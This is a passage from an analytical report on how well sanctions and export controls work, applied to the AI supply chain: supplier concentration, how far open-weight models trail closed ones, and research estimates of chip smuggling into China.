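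Outside options may also affect how many threats turn into sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues find that states were slightly less likely to have sanctions in force against much smaller countries before the 1970s, but have been more likely to since the 1990s. They suggest that small countries used to give in to threats from large ones but can now trade with many others, so more threats fail and become sanctions. If so, the growing number of sanctions is partly a sign that threats carry less leverage.

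### What predicts success

Studies of why some sanctions work have often contradicted each other. For example, some find that allies of the sanctioning state give in more readily than other targets, and others find the opposite. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) suspected that such results depended on which other factors each researcher included. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, they took 18 factors from the literature and ran a regression with every possible combination, 262,143 in all, on TIES cases from 1971 to 2000. They repeated the regressions for threats alone and for imposed sanctions alone.

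Major or severe economic costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were each associated with success in all three analyses, regardless of which other factors were included. The participation constraint predicts the result for costs. However, the dataset's coders judged those costs from sources such as newspapers and history books, and they may have been more inclined to call costs severe when they knew the target had given in.

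The result for institutions is harder to interpret. Targets gave in to groups of states in 51% of the TIES cases with known outcomes, and to single states in 31%. But in the regressions by Bapat and colleagues, having several sanctioning states made no consistent difference, while acting through an institution did. An institution may stop its members from taking over the trade that others give up. It may also act only in cases its members expect to win. The regressions cannot separate these explanations.

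A target's trade with the sanctioning state, as a share of its economy, was a weaker predictor. It was somewhat associated with the success of imposed sanctions, but not clearly with the success of threats. This measure is close to Hirschman's idea of dependence, but it reflects current trade, whereas leverage depends on what the target would still lose after finding other partners. Restrictions on exports to the target, which include chip controls, were associated with failure, but only in some regressions.

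### Third parties

Third parties can offset the effect of a sanction by trading with the target or giving it aid, a practice known as sanctions busting. Early's *Busted Sanctions* measures the effect of this practice in 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. The sanctions were far less likely to succeed when another country offset them through extensive trade with the target, or when the target received more foreign aid. Even one such trading partner could greatly reduce the chance of success, while a sudden fall in aid increased it.

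Sanctions busting through aid is rare because it costs the donor money. The Soviet Union supported Cuba for political reasons and had the resources to do it. Sanctions busting through trade needs no political motive, since firms do it for profit and their government only has to allow it.

Iran's gas exports to Turkey show how quickly traders can get around sanctions. In the spring of 2012 the European Union cut Iran off from SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, which made it hard for Iran to bring home payments for its fuel. Iran accepted Turkish lira for its gas, kept the money in Turkish banks and used it to buy gold, which the sanctions did not cover. Turkey's gold exports to Iran reached $1.8 billion in July. After the press reported on the trade, couriers began flying the gold to Dubai, mostly in their hand luggage. More than 200 ships a day sailed from Dubai to Iran. Turkey's gold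 exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. The United States later extended its sanctions to trade in precious metals with Iran, which curbed Turkey's part in the scheme.

Turkey and the Emirates are both American allies, which Early found to be typical of countries that trade on a sanctioned state's behalf. Early (2009), in *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, had already studied 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990 and found that close allies of the sanctioning state were more likely than other countries to do this. Many American allies have large, competitive economies whose firms can supply what American firms no longer sell. The alliance also protects them politically, because Washington may lose cooperation it needs for other purposes if it threatens a company in a friendly country.

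Some of this correlation may arise because having oil to sell both attracts trading partners and provides income that helps a country resist sanctions in other ways. Even so, a government that considers only its own rivals when estimating a target's outside option will probably underestimate that option.

### Enforcement and market share

A government imposes trade sanctions mostly by forbidding its own firms to do business with the target country. The firms may look for legal ways around the rule, or break it. Most formal models of sanctions leave out the firms' choices and assume the government cuts off the trade itself. Morgan and Kobayashi name one exception, a model by Bapat and Kwon in which firms are players alongside the two states.

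In that model, sanctions are most likely to succeed when the sanctioning state's firms hold a moderate share of the target's market. If they hold 10%, foreign competitors can easily replace them, so the target loses little. If they hold 90%, a full cut-off would hurt the target badly, but the firms would lose a great deal of business to foreign competitors, perhaps permanently. The firms then have a strong reason to resist the rule, and their government has a reason to enforce it weakly. With a moderate share, the cut-off can hurt the target while the government is still willing to enforce it.

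This qualifies the power formula of Clayton and colleagues, in which the damage from a cut-off always rises with the share the restricting party controls. The formula assumes that the cut-off happens. But a dominant seller has the most to lose from a restriction and often the most political influence to oppose it, as Nvidia has opposed export rules. The model also implies that governments tend to impose sanctions when conditions do not favour success. This may be because targets that expect strict enforcement concede before sanctions are imposed.

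Morgan and Kobayashi tested the more common kind of model, in which two governments bargain and each considers what the other has at stake. The sanctioning government does not know whether the target is tough or is weak and would give in once sanctions began. A weak target may therefore pretend to be tough, so the sanctioning government has to carry out some of its threats to make pretending risky. The model predicts, for instance, that threats work better when the sanctioning government cares more about the dispute, and that governments impose fewer sanctions when the cost to the target would be high, because a target that holds out despite that cost is probably tough.

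The evidence went against both predictions. Threats over security issues, assumed in the test to matter most to the sanctioning side, worked less often than other threats. Governments imposed sanctions more often when they expected them to cost the target a lot. None of the six predictions tested had consistent support.

The measures are rough, however, because every type of dispute coded as especially important to the sanctioning government, such as one over territory, is also coded as important to the target. Threats in those disputes may have failed because the target cared more about the issue than about its trade. It is harder to find an alternative explanation for the result on costs.

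Morgan and Kobayashi's explanation is that firms adjust. If a sanction cancels $3 million of trade a year, the target's firms pay once to find new partners or new lines of business, rather than losing $3 million every year until the sanction ends. After that, the sanction may hardly matter. A target might therefore resist at first to see whether the other government enforces the rule, but once it has paid to adjust, it has less reason to give in. Morgan and Kobayashi offer this as speculation, citing Krustev and Morgan's earlier finding that targets that give in usually do so within months. Both their account and the model that includes firms imply that what a sanction costs the target depends on how strictly the sanctioning government enforces it.

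### Where Russia's oil went

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, almost all scholars expected sanctions to do serious economic damage without making Russia withdraw. Russian oil is an example of how rerouting trade can limit even the economic damage. China and India took 26% of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75% in the first quarter of 2023, according to figures from Babina and others quoted by Felbermayr and colleagues. European countries, previously the largest buyers, were by then buying very little.

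These figures are shares of Russia's exports, so the number of barrels redirected also depends on the total. For every 100 barrels Russia exported in 2021, 26 went to China and India. If total exports were the same in early 2023, China and India took 75, and Russia had redirected 49 barrels, about two-thirds of what it used to sell elsewhere. If the total had fallen to 90, China and India took about 68, and Russia had redirected about 42.

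Russia lost some revenue even on the barrels it redirected, because it had fewer buyers to choose from and China and India paid less than they would have without the sanctions. If the discount was 20%, Russia would lose about 10% of its former revenue on the 49 redirected barrels alone, or 15% if China and India got the discount on all 75 barrels they bought. It would have lost 49% with no other buyers for the 49 barrels. In this example, Russia's outside option saved it most of the revenue at risk, but the sanctions still cost it money that the shipping figures do not measure.

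Revenue alone can also be misleading. If the world price of oil rose by 25% over the same period, Russia would earn about 6% more than before despite the 15% loss. The right comparison for judging the sanctions is the 25% increase it would have had without the discount.

Yalcin and colleagues estimated that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's overall trade with the sanctioning countries by about 24% relative to its trade with other countries. They used a standard model that predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. The American and Canadian sanctions had the largest effects, and the British and Japanese ones the smallest. Effects also varied widely within the European Union, although its members adopt sanctions together.

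The estimate is relative, so it could mean that trade with the sanctioning countries fell by 24% while other trade stayed the same, or that it fell by only 5% while other trade grew by 25%. Russia would be much better off in the second case. Yalcin and colleagues find signs of such growth. Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey increased by more than the diversion of existing trade would explain, as if trading with those countries had become cheaper. They warn that their estimates should be interpreted cautiously, but consider it possible that these gains outweighed Russia's losses.

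Sanctions against an oil exporter restrict what the target can sell, whereas chip controls restrict what the target can buy. In both cases, the target's loss depends on the terms other trading partners offer. An exporter accepts a lower price, and a buyer pays a higher price or takes an inferior product.

### What carries over to AI

These success rates cannot predict how a restriction on AI would fare. The Global Sanctions Database does not record individual products, so it cannot show how controls on a single advanced technology have fared. The mechanisms behind the rates are more useful than the averages. Chip exporters, like other exporters, have reason to resist rules that cost them sales. Allied countries with capable firms are as well placed to supply AI hardware as they were to supply Iran. A developer's threat to close an account can also work without the account being closed, and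 a list of closed accounts would then omit it.

The datasets cover governments pressuring other governments, while many AI restrictions come from companies. A developer can enforce its own rule by closing an account, without having to police anyone else's exports. But it cannot bar a rival from serving the same customer, and it has no counterpart to the international institutions whose involvement is associated with successful sanctions in the TIES data.

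A supplier's commercial customers may be easier to influence than states, however. Pape argues that nationalism makes states accept heavy losses rather than obey foreigners, whereas the parties to a trade dispute choose whatever leaves them richer. A business like Brook, the translation company, is like the parties to a trade dispute, so the low success rate of sanctions in political disputes may understate what a supplier can demand of it. A defence ministry that depends on the same supplier would probably behave more like the states Pape describes.

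Trained models also differ from oil and gold because anyone who holds the weights can copy them at almost no cost. Russia had to find a buyer and a ship for every cargo it redirected, whereas a single open-weight model can serve every user with suitable hardware, however many other developers join a ban. After releasing the model, its developer doesn't have to keep making a profit, as sanctions-busting traders do, or keep spending money, as the Soviet Union did to aid Cuba. The experience with smuggled and rerouted goods applies more directly to chips, because someone has to make, sell and transport each one.

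Finally, AI chips and models fall behind as better ones appear, while a barrel of oil stays as useful as it was. A target that has adjusted to losing one generation of chips may have to adjust again to losing the next, so a restriction could hurt it for longer than Morgan and Kobayashi's account of sanctions would suggest. Fast progress can also make a restriction obsolete, if the target gets access to something better than what was withheld. TIES cases with known end dates lasted 2.4 years on average, and the failed American sanctions in Early's book lasted almost nine. If a developer withheld today's best model for that long, anyone could probably get a replacement for free by the end.

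## Where in the AI supply chain is supply concentrated enough to matter?

The target of a restriction can switch suppliers only if someone else sells what it needs, and the number of possible sellers varies greatly along the AI supply chain. A business can choose among a dozen or so developers of language models, but only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in percent. If four companies hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so if the largest company bought the smallest, the index would rise to 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index, which is about 3.3 for the original four companies.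 American competition agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a concentration index for each layer of the AI supply chain and found that concentration rises steeply from the models back towards the raw materials.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
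| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

### Checking the figures

Arithmetic supports the indices for cloud and memory. Three cloud companies with 21% each would contribute 1,323 to the index, so 1,410 is about right for a market whose other suppliers are small. In memory, a leader with 57% and two rivals with 21.5% each give almost exactly 4,174. The shares come from commercial market trackers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) names the same few suppliers of memory, packaging and lithography, which supports the ranking of these layers but not the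 exact percentages.

The figure for models is less reliable because it comes from one day's data on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. Its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably spread their use more widely than companies that buy directly from one developer.

Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American developers' models handled 33%. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Usage and revenue can differ this much because Chinese models tend to be cheap, and a company that downloads one may pay its developer nothing.

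Akimitsu puts one company's share of the AI chip market, evidently Nvidia's, at 86%. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Nvidia alone would add about 7,400 points to the index at 86%, 4,400 at 66% and 2,500 at 50%. The market is highly concentrated by any of these measures, but they imply very different amounts of leverage.

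Part of the difference may come from chips that never reach the open market. Epoch AI's count includes chips that Google designs and mostly installs in its own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that these chips gave Google more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025. Google therefore depends on Nvidia less than the 66% suggests, and a company that doesn't design its own chips depends on it more. A buyer that switches to another designer still depends on TSMC, which makes nearly all AI chips. The main exception is Huawei, whose separate manufacturing chain supplied about 6% of chips in 2025.

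Akimitsu's cloud index is based on revenue from all kinds of cloud services, so it is only a rough guide to who controls AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta has no cloud business, so not all of this computing power is for rent.

A small customer can choose from the whole market that the index describes, but the largest AI developers have fewer options because few companies have enough chips to supply them. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

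### Why the index can mislead

The HHI treats all the suppliers in a market as interchangeable. The index for models corresponds to nearly nine equal suppliers. But a company that needs the best model for difficult programming may have only two or three to choose from, while one that summarises customer complaints can use almost any. Akimitsu argues that the chipmaking layers avoid this problem because each is a single step for which buyers have few or no ready substitutes. That is convincing for extreme ultraviolet lithography, but the needs of model customers vary too much for one index to describe them all.

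A supplier's leverage also depends on whether its competitors have spare capacity. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and a customer refused by one can turn to the other two only if they have output left to sell. In December 2025, a Micron executive described the gap between demand and supply as the worst in 25 years in the industry. If all three makers have already sold everything they can produce, a refusal from one may leave the customer with nothing. If their factories were half empty, each would have far less leverage, even though the HHI would be the same.

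A shortage also makes a supplier's threat to refuse a customer more believable. A supplier with a waiting list can sell that customer's share to the next in line and lose almost nothing, whereas in a glut it would lose the revenue.

The index also doesn't measure how hard it is to switch suppliers. Two customers may face the same nine suppliers, but one can change models by editing a line of code, while the other has spent months testing and adjusting its software to work with a particular model. Moving between cloud companies can be even harder.

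Some inputs with highly concentrated supply make up so little of a product's cost that a higher price hardly matters. Akimitsu shows that a 1% rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by less than 1%. But a chip that needs gallium cannot be made without it, so the danger is a complete loss of supply.

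The power formula handles this case poorly because it gives a tiny weight to an input that accounts for a tiny share of spending. That weighting is reasonable when buyers can partly replace the input, but not when production stops without it.

China placed gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared, so China's 99% share does not come from geology. Akimitsu cites an assessment that plants already processing ore and zinc could yield five times current production if they installed the equipment to recover gallium. An index of 9,804 therefore reflects what buyers can get today but is a poor guide to what they could get after several years of investment.

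### One company or one government

Part of the contrast between the two ends of the chain in Akimitsu's table comes from a difference in how suppliers are counted. The gallium figure counts all Chinese producers as one supplier, while the cloud figure counts Amazon, Microsoft and Google separately. If the United States government could direct all three, counting them as one supplier with a combined 63% share would put the cloud index at 3,969 or more.

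Akimitsu reports a concentration index for frontier models by company and by country, based on how many models each releases. The company index was about 490 in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 frontier models and American ones released 68, and those two shares alone give a country index of about 4,040. Akimitsu's country index for 2026 is higher, at 5,539, but it covers only 23 models released by July.

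The right count depends on who imposes the restriction. When one developer bans a class of customers, its rivals remain available, so the company count applies. When a government orders all its developers to stop serving someone, the country count is more accurate. The country count may even understate American power over chipmaking, since American rules also bind foreign companies that use American technology. It overstates a government's power wherever that government lacks the legal authority to direct its companies or is unwilling to accept the political consequences.

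The power formula gives different results depending on whether market share is measured by use or by revenue. On OpenRouter, no American developer has more than 19% of use, and all American developers together have 33%. If the market contained only OpenAI, Anthropic and the six Chinese firms, and OpenAI and Anthropic earned equal amounts, each of the two would have about 45% of revenue, and together they would have 91%.

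The table applies these shares to a company that spends 5% of its input budget on models, with the same returns to scale and elasticities of substitution (σ) as before.

| Who withdraws | Share controlled | Profit lost, σ = 2 | Profit lost, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, by OpenRouter use | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| All American developers, by OpenRouter use | 33% | 8% | 2% |
| OpenAI or Anthropic, by revenue | 45% | 11% | 3% |
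| OpenAI and Anthropic, by revenue | 91% | 38% | 11% |

A joint American withdrawal would harm a buyer much more than any single developer's ban. The loss would be roughly twice as large measured by use, and more than three times as large measured by revenue, where the buyer has hardly any alternatives left. The revenue shares probably exaggerate the loss, since a free model can be a good substitute and still earn nothing. The OpenRouter usage shares probably understate it for companies that cannot switch so easily.

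Market shares are only a proxy for what a buyer could get elsewhere. If a company buys all its models from one developer, that developer has a 100% share of its spending, and the formula would predict an unlimited loss even if the company could switch to a good rival within weeks.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

If every American developer of closed models withdrew, many customers would turn to the best open-weight model. How much they would lose by switching depends on how far that model trails the best closed one.

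In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models trailed closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps a common scale over time. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

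Open models' lag behind closed ones was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. Two earlier open models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, were 71 and 130 days behind when they were released. A closed developer's leverage is therefore likely to be greatest just before a major open release.

Other measures give longer lags, depending on the kind of work.

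| Measure | Source | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 months |

The index in the second row combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points on it, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The last two rows come from narrower tests listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

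Some of the variation may reflect how developers prepare for tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by roughly four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or by accident, to questions they have seen, so a customer with unusual work should probably expect a lag closer to eight to ten months.

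The gap between open and closed models also depends on the length of the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both can handle tasks of less than eight hours, but only closed models can handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, with open models about four months behind. Mozilla is a long-standing advocate of open software, but its estimate of the lag is close to Epoch AI's. Losing the best closed model might do little harm to a company with only short tasks, even though the gap in overall scores is real.

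Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. That would matter in a race between laboratories, but it doesn't affect ordinary customers, who couldn't have bought those models. A lag in months also doesn't fully measure what a customer loses. If progress becomes twice as fast, a model three months behind misses twice as much progress.

### American companies and Chinese models

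Companies have been choosing open-weight models even when they still have access to closed ones. After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported on 20 November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. The committees attribute this to the models' low cost, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance, and say that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at a competitive price and quality.

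The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

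Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer for these models, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use them. The three companies are also a small sample. The committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The committees compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's cheap network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that companies are becoming dependent on China, citing newer licences that require certain big customers to make their own deal with the developer, and reports that the Chinese government has considered limiting foreign use of the country's best models.

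That dependence is narrower than the comparison with Huawei suggests. Airbnb can keep running the Qwen models it already has if Alibaba stops releasing new ones. China could withhold the next version, but Airbnb would feel that loss only as its current model fell behind the alternatives. DoorDash might need six months to replace a model, which would be disruptive if the American government banned the one it uses, but a Chinese decision to stop releasing models would not force DoorDash to replace anything at once. The committees also worry about security flaws and hidden behaviour in the models, which are separate risks from a cut-off.

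American companies now have a stronger domestic option than they did when the report came out. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and Raschka ranks it as the best American open model. On 3 December, Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. By this measure, a company that had to give up Chinese models would fall back about three months.

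Airbnb and DoorDash adopted Chinese models when they were free to buy American ones, so their choice is not evidence of rerouting. It does show that large companies consider Chinese models good enough for everyday tasks, and a company that already runs one has done much of the work of switching. An American developer that threatened to cut Airbnb off would have less leverage now than before Airbnb installed Qwen.

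### Free weights, scarce hardware

The developer of an open-weight model can change the licence for future versions, and a government can forbid companies under its jurisdiction to use the model, but neither can delete the copies customers have already downloaded. The model therefore remains an outside option even if its developer goes bankrupt or regrets the release.

The customer still needs hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Tunguz 2026), which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 20 chips, not counting the memory needed to process requests. Epoch AI estimates that chips of that generation had an average price of around $25,600 in 2025, so 20 would cost about half a million dollars. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would halve the cost.

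Most companies would rent chips rather than buy them. The large American cloud companies offer open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a customer leaving a closed developer may not have to change its cloud provider. That customer may escape the developer's conditions but still be subject to the cloud company's. Marciniak (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that open weights make it easier to enter the market for models but don't remove dependence on advanced chips and the largest clouds.

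The location of the hardware also strengthens the American government's position. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The government can regulate data centres on its territory regardless of who developed the models running in them. Many users of a Chinese model may therefore still need American permission to run it, even if nobody can recall the model.

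Users who can wait need much less hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. If that still holds, a small user denied access to data-centre chips would still have a model to use, but it would be up to a year behind the frontier instead of three or four months.

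## How do restricted chips and computing power still reach Chinese developers?

Developers of the largest models need thousands of data-centre chips, and since October 2022 American rules have barred the export of the best ones to China. Chinese developers can still buy weaker foreign chips that the rules allow, smuggled chips or chips made in China, or rent computing power in data centres abroad. How much the controls hold them back depends on how much computing power each route supplies, and at what price.

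### The rules since 2022

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States requires licences for chips that exceed limits on calculating speed and on the speed of data exchange with other chips |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China |
| November 2023 | It requires licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world |
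| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next redesign |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, but China then restricts H20 imports |
| January 2026 | It begins to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case |
| August 2026 | China lets in the first H200s |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping licensed chips to China, and a new American rule covers data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies |

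Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fit the 2022 limits. They calculated about as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. In the year before the United States banned them too, Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The 2022 rule therefore denied China much less computing power than its wording suggests.

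The H20, which followed, had only about 15% of the H200's calculating power but unusually fast memory. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, or only 224,000 H100-equivalents. That unit doesn't count memory, though, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running finished models.

The 2026 policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, and its newer B200 is well over the limit.

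A seller must also certify that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The United States charges a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country on their way to China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

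American approval led to few sales. China issued its own import licences case by case, and most of each company's American-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter and then stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Those sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported that quarter. Part of the shortfall in China's chip supply since July 2025 is therefore due to Chinese policy rather than American controls.

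### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk estimated how many H100-equivalents China had obtained by each route.

| Route | Central estimate | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
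| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Just over half the total comes from smuggling and foreign rental, the two routes that get around the controls and the hardest to measure.

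A second ChinaTalk writer started instead from how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two compared results only after finishing. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but estimates this uncertain can also match by chance.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate: smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the computing power inside China and 3% of the world's. Smugglers have to divert chips from the legitimate supply chain and then sell them in China, so Epoch AI made a separate estimate of the total from each step.

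The evidence on diversion consists of indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. About 90% of these come from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Super Micro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. If 150,000 of the known chips reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and fewer than 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's central estimate from this evidence is 530,000.

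The evidence on resale comes from reporters who contacted sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might handle in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gave a central estimate of 700,000 chips.

| Evidence | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
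| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined range starts higher than either of the two original ranges because Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results, so a very low result from one was usually offset by a higher result from the other. Averaging is reasonable if the two estimates have unrelated errors. But both rely on press reports, and some cases appear in both, so the true total is more likely to be below 290,000 than the combined range implies. Epoch AI itself considers it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000.

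Other estimates are similar, though they are not independent. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed some of CNAS's assumptions about sellers. New evidence can also change the estimates considerably. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 figure from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of the Super Micro case.

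Trade statistics can point to smuggling that no one has admitted or detected. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. The mismatch supports the view that smuggling is large, but two countries' records can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. Some of these servers may also belong to cases already on the list, so the estimate can't simply be added to the other evidence.

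C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found much smaller quantities in public records but learned more about the buyers. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Most of these buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Both sums are far smaller than the Malaysian mismatch, though C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. A purchase of 56 chips would make no difference to a company training a frontier model, but it can matter to a military laboratory with modest needs.

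### Prosecutions and Nvidia's testimony

The largest prosecution began in 2026, when the US Justice Department charged several Super Micro employees and arrested a company executive. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to a company that could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment describes $510 million of servers reaching China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes in its model that at least half of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

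Earlier cases were smaller. In December 2025 the department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. A month earlier it had charged four people with buying chips for China through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no real business in chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the defendants in both cases allegedly gave false destinations for the goods. In another case, the founders of ALX Solutions, a California company, set it up 20 days after the licence requirement for the chips began. They allegedly exported chips from October 2022 to July 2025, nearly three years, before they were charged.

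The allegations about Megaspeed come from press investigations. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspections found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as diverted but allows that none of them may have reached China. If none did, the total for known cases would fall from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000.

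On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang had a commercial interest in denying the smuggling, so his admission is good evidence that it exists. But he gave no quantity, so his testimony doesn't narrow the estimates of its scale.

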